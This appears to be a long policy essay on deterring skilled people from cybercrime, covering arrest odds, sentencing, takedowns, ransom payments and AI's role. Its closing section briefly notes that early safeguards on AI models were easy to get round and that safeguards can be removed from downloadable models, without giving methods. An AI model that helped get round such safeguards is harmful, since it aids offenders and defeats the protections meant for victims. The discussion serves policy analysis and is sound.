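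Dutch researchers have evaluated Hack_Right with qualitative methods, which can show whether participants and supervisors find the scheme useful, but not how many participants would have reoffended without it. No published trial seems to compare participants in either scheme with similar young people who did not take part. That comparison matters because these schemes tend to attract people who admit what they did and want to change, and who might have stopped anyway.

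Legal protection helps people who already want to use their skills honestly. A researcher who reports a flaw without the owner's permission may face a lawsuit or prosecution, which makes honest work less attractive. Suppose the administrator could earn $24,000 a year from reporting flaws, but had a 3% yearly chance of a legal dispute that would cost her $100,000. Honest reporting would be worth an average of $21,000 a year to her, less than the $22,000 she could expect from crime.

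In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and state prosecutors can still bring charges. The policy's effect on crime is unknown. The policy costs the government almost nothing, but it does little for a graduate who cannot yet find flaws worth reporting.

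## The chance and the cost of being caught

The fifth premise of the argument that AI tips skilled people towards crime is that expected punishment will not rise enough to offset what AI adds to criminal pay. Expected punishment costs the administrator only $3,000 a year, and it might have to rise a long way. If AI doubled her criminal take-home pay from $40,000 to $80,000, the police would have to raise her chance of punishment from 1% to more than 14% to offset the gain.

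### From a crime to a conviction

An online criminal goes to prison only if somebody notices the crime and reports it, the police find a lead, the lead identifies a suspect, officers can arrest him and prosecutors can prove the case. The chance of conviction is the product of the chances at each step, so it can be tiny even when each step has a fair chance of success. If each of the five steps succeeded a third of the time, one crime in 243 would lead to a conviction.

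England and Wales publish unusually detailed figures. The table combines a household survey by the Office for National Statistics with police records from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. Computer misuse mainly means hacking and viruses.

| Year to March 2025 | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, estimated from the survey | 4,200,000 | 692,000 |
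| Recorded offences | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences referred to a police force | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offences leading to a charge or summons | 5,530 | 61 |

For computer misuse, the three steps succeed about 8%, 4% and 2.8% of the time, so there is one charge for every 11,300 incidents. For fraud, there is one for every 760. The chance of conviction is lower still, because some people charged are acquitted. Offline crime is much more likely to lead to a charge. According to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), police charged someone for 9.1% of recorded thefts and 10.5% of recorded robberies, compared with 0.11% of recorded computer misuse offences a year earlier. There are no newer figures for online crime yet because the reporting system changed in December 2025.

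The rows do not cover exactly the same crimes. The survey covers households, while the records include crimes against companies, and two industry bodies reported three-quarters of the recorded frauds. Charges are often for offences from earlier years. London's Metropolitan Police also had trouble submitting its data, so the total of 61 charges may be too low. But even the previous year's 147 charges would be only about one for every 7,000 incidents.

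Investigations of computer misuse and fraud often fail at different steps. Police closed 68% of their computer misuse cases without identifying a suspect. For fraud the figure was 29%, and in another 30% of cases the police had a suspect and a willing victim but not enough evidence. Better tools for tracing offenders would therefore help most with computer misuse, while fraud investigators also need help gathering evidence. More reporting would achieve little by itself if the police could not investigate the extra cases.

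An American estimate is similarly low. In *To Catch a Hacker*, Eoyang, Peters and colleagues counted at most 927 arrests for computer crime in 2016 against 298,728 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, or 0.31%. Assuming that one victim in six reports the crime, they put the true rate at about 0.05%. Most of the arrests were for hacking, but the complaints include many ordinary online frauds. Counting only the 193,700 complaints that the researchers regarded as serious attempted breaches gives 0.48%, or 0.08% after adjusting for under-reporting. Better figures are hard to produce because nobody coordinates American cybercrime statistics, as Fuller (2025) explains in *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data*.

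All these are chances per offence, and the yearly test needs a chance per offender. A fraudster who commits 1,000 offences a year takes the risk 1,000 times. Roughly,

p = q·N / j

where q is the share of offences that lead to a charge, N is the number of offences a typical offender commits in a year and j is the number of offences in a typical offender's charges. Using the British rate for computer misuse, an offender who commits 1,000 offences a year and would face ten charges if caught has a yearly risk of about 0.9%. For one who commits 100, it is 0.09%. Nobody has good data on N or j, so either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

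A rough estimate for ransomware is similar. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted 418 police actions against cybercrime announced between 2021 and mid-2025. In its analysis, published by The Hacker News (2026), 22 of them were arrests for extortion, or about five a year. If each of those police actions caught two people, and the 138 ransomware groups active in 2025 had ten members each, a member's yearly risk of arrest would be about 0.7%.

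### Where the offender lives

That average probably combines a risk of several per cent for some people with almost none for others. If half of those gang members lived in countries that would never extradite them, the other half would face a risk of 1.4%.

*The prosecution gap*, a TechTarget article, reports that in every significant cybercrime conviction of recent years the defendant was in a country that cooperated with an American extradition request. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China. American prosecutors indicted Maksim Yakubets of the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019 and offered $5 million for his capture, but he is apparently still in Moscow. In May 2024 they indicted Dmitry Khoroshev, the alleged administrator of LockBit, who has not been arrested either.

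Russians made up 23% of the 365 offenders whose nationality Orange Cyberdefense could establish, and Americans 11%. In US federal courts, however, 71% of the people sentenced for fraud involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web were US citizens, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024). Only 525 people who had used hacking received a federal sentence for any crime between 2014 and 2021, about 66 a year.

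A suspect who leaves a safe haven may be arrested. Georgia handed a ransomware negotiator to the United States, and Morocco handed over the hacker Sébastien Raoult. If a Russian programmer values foreign travel at $5,000 a year, an indictment that keeps him at home costs him that much each year. A hacker who stays in Russia also depends on officials who may change their minds. Russia prosecutes some hackers itself, and in the Orange Cyberdefense data it is among the countries that took part in the most police actions.

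Offenders everywhere can get some of this protection by spreading their servers across countries that do not cooperate with each other. Treaties are meant to make this harder. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, has more than 80 parties, but Russia and China are not among them. A newer United Nations convention had 74 signatories by mid-2026, but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect.

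### Certainty, speed and severity

In Becker's formula, certainty and severity of punishment deter a risk-neutral offender equally, but the evidence favours certainty. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, found that adding police or deploying them in better places consistently reduced crime, while making long sentences longer had at most a modest effect. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed two decades of economic research and found that crime responded to policing and to attractive legal jobs, with far less evidence that it responded to harsher punishment.

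In a later essay, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the point to the certainty of being caught, as distinct from what happens afterwards. He relied on five studies of imprisonment:

- A randomised trial found that the imminent threat of a short spell in jail got people to pay overdue fines.
- Californians with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crime it prevented.
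- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and faced adult courts.
- A national survey of young Americans also found no convincing fall in offending at the age of majority, although they believed that their risk of jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points.

One reason that arrest matters so much is that it can cost someone a job, a reputation and friends before any trial. Expected punishment is then

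a·(A + c·S)

where a is the chance of arrest, A the cost of the arrest itself, c the chance of conviction after arrest and S the cost of the sentence. Suppose the administrator's 1% is her chance of arrest, an arrest would cost her $100,000, and she would then have an 80% chance of a sentence that costs $250,000. Her expected punishment is still $3,000. Raising the chance of arrest by a tenth adds $300 to it, and raising the sentence by a tenth adds only $200. The gap is wider for people with good careers, who lose more from the arrest.

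The reviews deal mainly with offline crime, where the sight of a police car can deter a burglar without an arrest. Hackers don't encounter patrols, so the finding that longer sentences add little deterrence probably applies to them better than the finding that more police deter crime.

Evidence on the speed of punishment is thinner. NSI (2024), an American research company, ranks it second as a deterrent, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious, because a person might reasonably want to get a prison term over with. Justice for cybercrime is slow. In May 2026 an American judge sentenced Deniss Zolotarjovs, the Conti-linked negotiator whom Georgia had extradited, more than four years after the gang's chats leaked. An offender who discounts the future by 20% a year would give a punishment four years away less than half the weight of an immediate one.

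### A treaty against cybercrime

Hui, Kim and Wang, in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, tested whether the Budapest Convention deterred denial-of-service attacks, the kind that stresser services sell. According to a summary published by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017), they studied attacks on 106 countries over 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of the countries had signed the convention, 12 of them with reservations, meaning they opted out of some of its terms.

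Enforcing the convention was associated with 11.8% fewer attacks on average, and up to 68.7% fewer in countries that enforced it in full. Countries that entered reservations about international cooperation saw no such decline. One of these reservations concerned preserving stored computer data for foreign investigators, which suggests that attackers worry about whether evidence will be preserved and shared across borders.

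Some of the attacks moved to countries that did not enforce the convention, so comparing the two groups of countries exaggerates the benefit of enforcement. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have 100 attacks, and enforcement in one moves ten of them to the other. The first now has 90 and the second 110, a gap of 20, although the total is unchanged. Hui and colleagues therefore concluded that piecemeal enforcement has an ambiguous effect on cybercrime as a whole.

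An earlier paper is closer to the yearly test because it looks at which countries attacks come from. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, found that joining the convention cut the attacks coming from a country by about 16% to 25%, in data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007. Neither study is an experiment, and governments that join a treaty may improve their police and network security at the same time. Denial-of-service attacks were also cruder then than ransomware is now. Still, skilled offenders seem to respond to changes in legal risk.

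### What offenders believe

Deterrence depends on the perceived risk of punishment. *Arrested Development* cites several studies that compared people's beliefs about that risk with the actual risk, and none found a relationship. If that holds for cybercrime, even doubling the number of arrests might not deter people who haven't heard about them.

Cybercriminals may be better informed than most about the risk of being caught. Ken Bagnall, whose security company works with the FBI and Europol, told TechTarget that attackers often choose their targets by how difficult prosecution would be. Hui and colleagues reproduce 2008 posts from a hacker forum in which users advise each other to learn the law and use it to their advantage. Established offenders like these probably know that the risk is low.

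Beginners are more likely to misjudge the chance of being caught. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so a small change in a very low perceived risk can have a large effect. Suppose the administrator treats a 1% risk as 4% and a 2% risk as 6%. Doubling the real risk from 1% to 2% would then add $6,000 to the punishment she expects, instead of $3,000.

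This is the main argument for warning messages, such as an online advert shown to people who search for an illegal hacking service. Adverts are cheap and can reach people before their first offence. They may work best on recruits like the teenagers New America describes, who may not know that their first tasks are crimes.

Changing beliefs may not be enough, however. The young Americans surveyed expected adult courts to be harsher but offended about as much as before. An accurate warning can also backfire, because someone who imagines a 4% chance of arrest would be reassured to learn that one computer misuse incident in 11,300 leads to a charge. Police therefore have reason to publicise individual arrests and to tell suspects they have been identified.

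### What a sentence costs a skilled person

Those the police do catch are punished severely. In fraud cases involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, US federal judges imposed an average sentence of 36 months, compared with 22 months in other fraud cases. In 63% of the cases involving technology, judges went below the range recommended by the sentencing guidelines. Recent sentences for well-known hackers have been longer than the 36-month average.

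| Offender | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Noah Urban | Member of Scattered Spider, a group made up largely of teenagers | 10 years and $13 million in restitution, August 2025 |
| Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin | Security professionals who carried out ransomware attacks | 4 years each, April 2026 |
| Deniss Zolotarjovs | Ransomware negotiator | 8½ years, May 2026 |

Goldberg and Martin worked for companies that help victims of such attacks. A developer on the US median salary of $135,980 who received the same four-year sentence would lose about $544,000 in pay. If he values his freedom at $50,000 a year, that adds $200,000, and earning 30% less for ten years after his release would add another $408,000. The total is about $1.15 million, nearly four times the administrator's $300,000, so even a 1% yearly risk of this sentence has an expected cost of $11,500 a year. Many offenders seem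 to have something to lose. In the Commission's data, 22% of those who used these technologies had a college degree, compared with 6% of other people sentenced, and 71% were in the category with the least criminal history.

Urban's longer sentence adds less deterrence than its length suggests. Suppose prison costs a young man $110,000 a year in lost pay and freedom, and he discounts the future by 20% a year. Four years would cost him about $342,000 in today's terms and ten years about $553,000, so a sentence two and a half times as long would feel only 62% worse. The restitution order also adds less than it appears to. Paying off $13 million at $6,000 a year would take more than 2,000 years, so he effectively loses a share of his later wages.

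The consequences of being caught also depend on age. Some legal systems shield minors from prosecution, and a 16-year-old has no career to lose. But the consequences for young hackers can still be severe. In 2023 a British court sent Arion Kurtaj, an 18-year-old member of the hacking group Lapsus$, to a secure hospital indefinitely.

New America puts the average age of arrest for cybercrime at 19, but in the Orange Cyberdefense data the largest group was 35- to 44-year-olds, at 37% of the 193 offenders whose age was known. The Orange Cyberdefense data includes people who are wanted or under sanctions, and it probably misses many minors because their cases stay private. If teenagers account for a larger share of arrests than of profits, one reason may be that gangs give them the jobs most likely to lead to arrest.

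### How AI can make offenders harder to catch

Police often catch criminals through other people. If an offender has five accomplices and each has a 2% chance of informing on him in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If AI takes over four of their jobs, that chance falls to 2%. A smaller group also leaves fewer messages and payments for an investigator or leaker to find, such as those that exposed Conti's payroll.

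AI can also remove clues to where an offender comes from, such as the awkward phrasing and spelling mistakes that once helped victims recognise a foreign fraudster and helped investigators guess his first language. Long gaps in activity can show an offender's time zone, but automated tools work at any hour. Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, list anonymity, automation and reach across borders among the features that make online crime hard to detect and investigate.

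A large rise in crime could lower the chance of arrest per attack even if offenders were no harder to identify. If attacks rose by 60% and the police made the same number of arrests, that chance would fall by 37.5%. In England and Wales, reports of computer misuse rose 36% in the year to March 2025 while charges fell 59%. AI was not necessarily the cause, since survey estimates of incidents fell that year and the police had changed how they chose cases.

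An offender who commits more crimes has more chances of being caught. If AI lets a fraudster commit ten times as many offences, and each is half as likely to lead to a charge, his yearly risk of being charged still rises about fivefold. Whether AI raises or lowers that risk therefore depends partly on whether he uses it to commit more crimes or to spend less time on the same number.

### The records AI leaves behind

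Offenders who use a commercial AI model send their instructions to a company that may keep them. Investigators can then get evidence of what the offenders asked for, when, and how they paid, which was rarely available when offenders worked from downloaded scripts. Anthropic was able to describe how an extortionist and a group of state-sponsored spies used Claude in 2025 because it could examine their activity.

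Such evidence leads to an arrest only if another series of steps succeeds. Suppose an AI company notices one criminal session in 1,000, and an offender runs 2,000 sessions a year. The company has an 86% chance of noticing him at least once. If its records identify him 20% of the time, the police take up one case in ten, and half the suspects live where the police can arrest them, his yearly chance of being arrested this way is about 0.9%. That would nearly double the administrator's risk.

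| Change | Yearly chance of arrest from AI records |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Records identify the user 90% of the time | 3.9% |
| Police also take up three cases in ten | 11.7% |

Proof of identity can therefore make a large difference. The company can require it only for models with strong hacking ability, just as banks ask more questions about large transfers. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, at first giving access only to selected organisations. Hui and colleagues similarly suggested registering visitors to internet cafés. If the company only closes the account, the offender loses some time and money, which adds to k, but faces no punishment.

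Identity checks are imperfect. North Korea's programmers, for example, get remote jobs under false names. An offender can also borrow or buy somebody else's identity, but that costs money and involves another person who might talk.

The last row of the table depends on the police. AI can help them sort evidence, which now takes too long, but only evidence they are able to obtain. One person would need 468 hours to read the 168,624 leaked Conti messages at ten seconds each, and a model could sort them first. Britain's fraud bureau already groups reports that seem to involve the same suspects, and better software could find more of these links. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) urges police forces to adopt AI, but also warns that encrypted messaging and legal barriers between countries make it harder for them to identify suspects.

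### Privacy, and models that nobody monitors

Monitoring every user to catch a few criminals would expose many innocent people to suspicion. Suppose 100 million people use a model, 1,000 of them for crime, and a filter catches 90% of the criminals while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 criminals and about 100,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of the people flagged would be innocent. Security researchers would be among the most likely to be flagged, because finding a flaw to report looks much like finding one to exploit. If they stopped using the model, legal work would become less rewarding, the opposite of the policy's aim.

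Monitoring fewer people reduces the problem. If only 100,000 people had access to a strong hacking model and 200 of them were criminals, the same filter would flag 180 criminals and about 100 innocent people. Companies could then have staff check each case and give records to the police only under a court order. Verified researchers could work with fewer interruptions. Companies would still hold sensitive records that hackers could steal or repressive governments could demand, and people in some countries would have good reason not to hand over proof of identity.

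Companies also cannot monitor offenders who run AI on their own computers, and tighter checks on commercial models would push some offenders to do this. If the best models, such as Mythos Preview, remained available only through companies, these offenders would have to accept a weaker model to avoid leaving records. This tradeoff would last only until models that anyone can download became as capable. Running a model privately, however, does not hide the ransom payment or the traces on a victim's network.

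Records and identity checks raise the risk most for skilled people who live where the police can reach them, such as Goldberg and Martin. These measures would add little to the risk for Khoroshev, because American prosecutors already know his name.

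## Reducing what crime brings in

American prosecutors cannot arrest Khoroshev, the alleged administrator of LockBit, while he stays in Russia. But in 2024 police in other countries seized the gang's servers, and its income collapsed. Measures like this lower gross criminal income (g) or raise the cost of offending (k) without an arrest. They can affect criminals in safe havens because online crime depends on people and companies abroad, including victims who pay, exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into cash, companies that register web addresses and, increasingly, AI companies.

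If the administrator lived in a country that would never extradite her, she would face almost no expected punishment, and crime would be worth $25,000 to her, $1,000 more than legal work. Cutting her criminal take-home pay by 5%, or $2,000, would keep her in her legal job.

### Closing criminal services

The best evidence on closures comes from stresser services, because police have acted against them repeatedly and researchers can count the attacks. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, recorded attacks with decoy machines that look like computers the services can exploit. They modelled the trend and seasonal pattern of weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, applied a similar method to two later waves of seizures,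 using four sets of attack data.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its stresser section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing linked to the vDOS service, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close the Webstresser service, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of the creators of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
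| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | – |

A 32% fall for ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as normally happen in 3.2 weeks, or 6% of a year's total. The 2022 seizures prevented at most 2.4 weeks' worth. Even these figures may overstate the effect of police action. Collier and colleagues searched for dips and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a chance fall for the effect of an event. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), an independent study of the FBI's 2018 action, found a smaller temporary fall. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, so some of the 2022 fall might have happened without the seizures.

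The 2018 action seems to have affected people whom the FBI could not arrest. Attacks on Russian targets fell 33% for nine weeks, and Collier and colleagues think most attackers choose victims in their own country, often rival video-game players. But the Webstresser arrests had no significant effect on attacks on Russian targets, perhaps because users in Russia did not fear arrest. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled after those arrests, probably in revenge on the Dutch police who led the operation.

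Closures affect the sellers more than the attack totals suggest. Of the 48 services that police seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, and 23 never did. The operators of two openly gave up, advertising their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance work, including an offer of very cheap programming in several languages. At least one offender evidently compared crime with legal work and chose legal work.

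Vu and colleagues found that the new sites of the services that came back attracted 80–90% fewer visits in total than all the seized sites had before. Only about half the services returned, so the average loss for each was smaller, at around 57% if visits fell from 22,500 a day across 48 services to 5,000 across 25. If payments fell in proportion, a service that had made $6,000 a month would make about $2,600. New rivals entered the market, so the number of attacks recovered even though the original sellers still earned less.

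The second wave worked less well because sellers had prepared for it. All 11 services returned, and the nine that police had already seized once typically took only an hour to get a newly registered domain working. Sellers had also started to avoid American companies. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

AI can speed up rebuilding, but when rebuilding takes only an hour there is little time left to save. A seller whose service is seized mainly loses customers' trust, which AI cannot easily restore. AI may weaken seizures more by helping customers write their own tools, which would leave police with no service to close. But better software could help police find replacement sites. A service that returns after two days and then runs for four months is offline less than 2% of the time. If police seized it after a week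 instead, it would be offline 22% of the time. However, the delay comes mainly from gathering evidence and getting legal orders, and AI can shorten only part of that.

Police can also reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets grew faster than before. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but the effect disappeared soon after they ended. Police seized 53 more domains in April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Vu and colleagues do not expect such actions to eliminate the market. Their summary of the study, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), describes the aim as making sure the market never feels stable. That instability lowers g for a skilled person weighing a criminal business against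 a salary.

### What happened to LockBit

In February 2024 agencies from 12 countries seized LockBit's servers and gained access to its internal systems. The gang's revenue fell by almost 80%, according to Chainalysis figures that Castaño and colleagues cite. LockBit was back online within about a week, but the database leaked in 2025 suggests it had become a much weaker business. At least seven of its earlier affiliates seem to have stayed, and most of the other accounts belonged to newcomers.

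Police also found that LockBit had kept the data of victims who had paid to have it deleted. Servers cost little to replace, but this discovery damaged the gang's most valuable asset, its reputation, and gave future victims less reason to pay.

Affiliates probably lost much less than the gang's leaders. An affiliate who needed a month to join another gang would lose about 8% of a year's income. Known payments across all ransomware fell by about a fifth, far less than 80%, from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $892 million in 2024, though the two figures come from different organisations. Other groups took over part of LockBit's business, and the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025.

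AI weakens this approach if it lets affiliates work without a gang. Coveware, a company that helps extortion victims, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that "lone wolves", who work without a gang's brand, accounted for 17% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, more than any gang. Coveware does not attribute this share to AI, and affiliates who distrust gangs after LockBit have reason to work alone even without AI.

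### Fewer victims pay, but payments have not collapsed

Ransom income depends on the number of victims, the share who pay and the amount they pay. The table combines Chainalysis's estimates with US Treasury data for 2022 and 2023 summarised by the law firm Orrick (2025).

| Year | Known ransom payments | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Somewhat more than in 2025 | – |
| 2022 | About $620 million | 78.9% |
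| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 28.8% |

The shares come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the latest totals come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The 8% fall in 2025 may not be real, because Chainalysis keeps finding more payments after it publishes each total. Its first total for 2024 was $813 million, slightly below its first total for 2025, which it expects to rise to $900 million. Gray and colleagues reported that its first total for 2021 was only a little over $600 million.

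Income per attack has fallen much more clearly. Claimed attacks rose 50% while total income stayed roughly the same, so each attack brought in about a third less. An offender could make up the loss by attacking 50% more victims, and AI may help him do so. If the extra attacks come from additional offenders instead, each offender earns less.

It is uncertain how far the payment rate has fallen, because different organisations see different victims. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports that 23% of Coveware's clients paid in that quarter. Coveware's rate reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026. GuidePoint, another response company, put the rate under 21% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026). But in a 2026 Sophos survey, 48% of victims whose data attackers had encrypted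 paid, much as in earlier years. A survey by the security company Proofpoint put the worldwide share at 54%, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

Part of the gap may come from extortionists shifting to stealing data and threatening to publish it, without encrypting it. Only 15% of Coveware's clients paid in such cases in the second quarter of 2026. If 48% of victims pay after encryption and 15% after theft alone, a rise in theft alone from 20% to 60% of cases would cut the overall payment rate from 41% to 28%, even with victims of each kind as likely to pay as before. But Sophos found that the share of attacks ending in encryption rose from 50% to 56%, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

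Victims have good reason to doubt a promise to delete stolen data. LockBit broke such promises, and in Britain 22% of organisations that paid faced further extortion, according to Proofpoint. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) argues that stealing data from hundreds of companies through one software flaw no longer pays reliably. Coveware expects gangs to return to encryption, which gives victims a stronger reason to pay. Refusing to pay for the deletion of stolen data may therefore change the kind of attack more than the number of attacks.

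The remaining money is becoming more concentrated. The average payment among Coveware's clients rose 176% in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. A group called Silent Ransom caused much of the difference by stealing confidential files from prominent law firms. In October, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecast that such groups would affect most of the 100 largest American law firms. Coveware sells help to such victims, but its payment figures support the idea that a few offenders who choose targets well can still make a lot of money while the typical offender earns less.

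AI makes it harder for victims to refuse to pay by helping extortionists find the most damaging material in what they steal. Lower payments may also encourage extortionists to use AI. Lyne and MacColl argue in a RUSI commentary that criminals innovate when a source of income closes, and that widespread use of AI agents is unlikely while existing methods remain profitable. Google Cloud similarly expects falling profits to push some gangs towards more aggressive extortion or other uses of their access to victims' systems. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that ransomware activity was still at record levels that quarter.

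### Should governments ban ransom payments?

The argument for banning ransom payments is that each one helps the victim who pays but encourages attacks on others. Suppose an affiliate pays $10,000 for access to a network and keeps $160,000 of each $200,000 ransom. If 29% of victims pay, he expects to make about $36,000 per attack, before counting his time. He breaks even when 6.25% pay, so a ban that cut the rate to 5% would make the attacks unprofitable.

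AI makes that standard harder to meet. If AI cut the cost of access to $1,000, the attacker would break even with only 0.6% of victims paying, and would make an average of $7,000 per attack if 5% paid. A ban would then deter him only if almost all victims obeyed it.

The main objection to banning ransom payments is that a ban hurts victims at the worst moment. A manufacturer without working backups might lose $3 million, and perhaps close, because it was not allowed to pay a $200,000 ransom. A hospital might have to turn patients away. Some victims would pay secretly, which would hide the crime from the police and let the gang threaten to reveal the illegal payment.

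A ban on ransom payments is worthwhile only if it prevents enough attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks a year cost their victims $1 million each, and a ban costs an extra $500,000 for each of the 29% of victims who would have paid. The average attack would then cost $1.145 million, so the ban would reduce total losses only if it prevented more than about 13% of attacks. Gangs might also attack more at first to test whether the government would back down.

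Governments have mostly chosen partial bans on ransom payments and reporting rules. North Carolina barred its public bodies from paying in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and require other victims to tell the authorities before paying. Since May 2025 Australia has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours.

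A ban on ransom payments that covers only the public sector at least targets frequent payers. Among state and local governments whose data attackers had encrypted, 72% paid the ransom, the highest share of any sector in the Sophos survey. However, gangs that know about the ban can turn to private companies, and gangs that don't will attack public bodies anyway. Two American states also account for too few of the world's victims to show how a national ban would work.

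Reporting rules do less to reduce criminals' income directly, but they cost victims less. Quick reports give police a chance to trace the money before the gang launders it, and requiring victims to report before they pay lets officials point out alternatives. Chainalysis gives regulatory scrutiny and better incident response as reasons why fewer victims pay, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Insurance encourages victims to pay, because a policy that covers 80% of a $200,000 ransom leaves the company paying only $40,000.

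### Intercepting the money

Ransoms are easiest to intercept where victims buy the cryptocurrency. Over 90% of the ransom payments that Gray and colleagues identified for Conti came from either Gemini, an American exchange, or a group of Bitcoin addresses whose owner they could not identify, possibly a trading desk or a company that negotiates for victims. These two sources could have held up the payments by delaying suspicious transfers. Their true share of Conti's ransoms is probably lower, because the researchers' search for unknown ransoms missed any that came from less reputable sources.

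The money could also be lost after Conti received it. Many members had their salaries sent to exchanges that check customers' identities, such as Gemini and Binance. Those exchanges can freeze an account wherever its owner lives. A 5% chance of losing the proceeds lowers expected pay by 5%, which would be enough to keep the administrator in legal work if she lived in a safe haven.

In October 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had seized about 127,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $15 billion, linked to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. They accused him of running scam compounds, and he was still at large. The seizure was worth about 18 times the known ransom payments for all of 2025.

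Sanctions make it illegal for companies to deal with a named person or business. In 2022 the United States sanctioned Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange that had handled some of Conti's ransoms, but it kept operating. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its servers and froze more than $26 million. According to the US Treasury, Garantex's staff then created a successor, Grinex, which the United States sanctioned that August.

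Criminals can still launder large sums, which Chainalysis estimated at more than $82 billion in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency received by people and businesses under sanctions rose 694% in a year. Much of that growth came from governments, so it doesn't show that sanctions fail against gangs. Chainalysis believes sanctions and the closure of criminal hosting companies have raised offenders' costs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable*.

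How easily police can seize criminal proceeds also depends on the currency. The companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, can freeze them. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, and ransomware payments are still mostly in Bitcoin, according to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. To seize these payments, police must wait until the money reaches an exchange or find the private keys that control it.

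Payment companies can also cut criminal services off from customers. PayPal closed accounts linked to stresser services, and only 11% of the PayPal customers of vDOS, one such service, switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The extra trouble drove most of those customers away, though the service probably remained profitable.

Exchanges can use AI to spot signs of money laundering across millions of transfers, while criminals can use it to forge identity documents. Identity checks that rely on an image of a document or face are therefore likely to weaken first. Suppose a launderer applies for ten accounts and the exchange detects eight, leaving him two. If better forgeries cut the number detected to five, he would have five.

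### Safeguards on AI models

AI companies can raise k by refusing criminal requests and closing accounts. Hughes and colleagues found that offenders mostly use ordinary commercial AI products instead of tools made for crime, so these companies' safeguards affect most offenders. The researchers also saw encouraging signs that safeguards and saturation were limiting new kinds of harm.

Safeguards mainly take up an unskilled user's time. If he earns $300 a week from 20 hours of online fraud, and refusals add ten hours of failed attempts, his earnings fall from $15 an hour to $10. The forum study cannot isolate this effect, since beginners who got little from AI may have lacked the knowledge to use its answers. They also had ready-made scripts, which safeguards do not affect. At least some early safeguards were easy to get round, as the makers of one withdrawn criminal chatbot admitted.

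Safeguards that stop only beginners could even help skilled offenders by reducing competition. In the fishing model, income from fraud settles at the lowest wage any recruit could earn legally, say $20 an hour. If only people who could earn $40 legally could get around the safeguards, fewer people would commit fraud and each would earn closer to $40.

Restricting commercial AI models has a limited effect on what crime brings in, because offenders can also use models that anyone can download. The makers of these models cannot withdraw them or stop people removing the safeguards. If downloadable models are nine months behind the best commercial ones, restricting a commercial model delays offenders by about nine months. The delay is much more useful if software owners have access to the restricted model and use the time to find and repair flaws with it.

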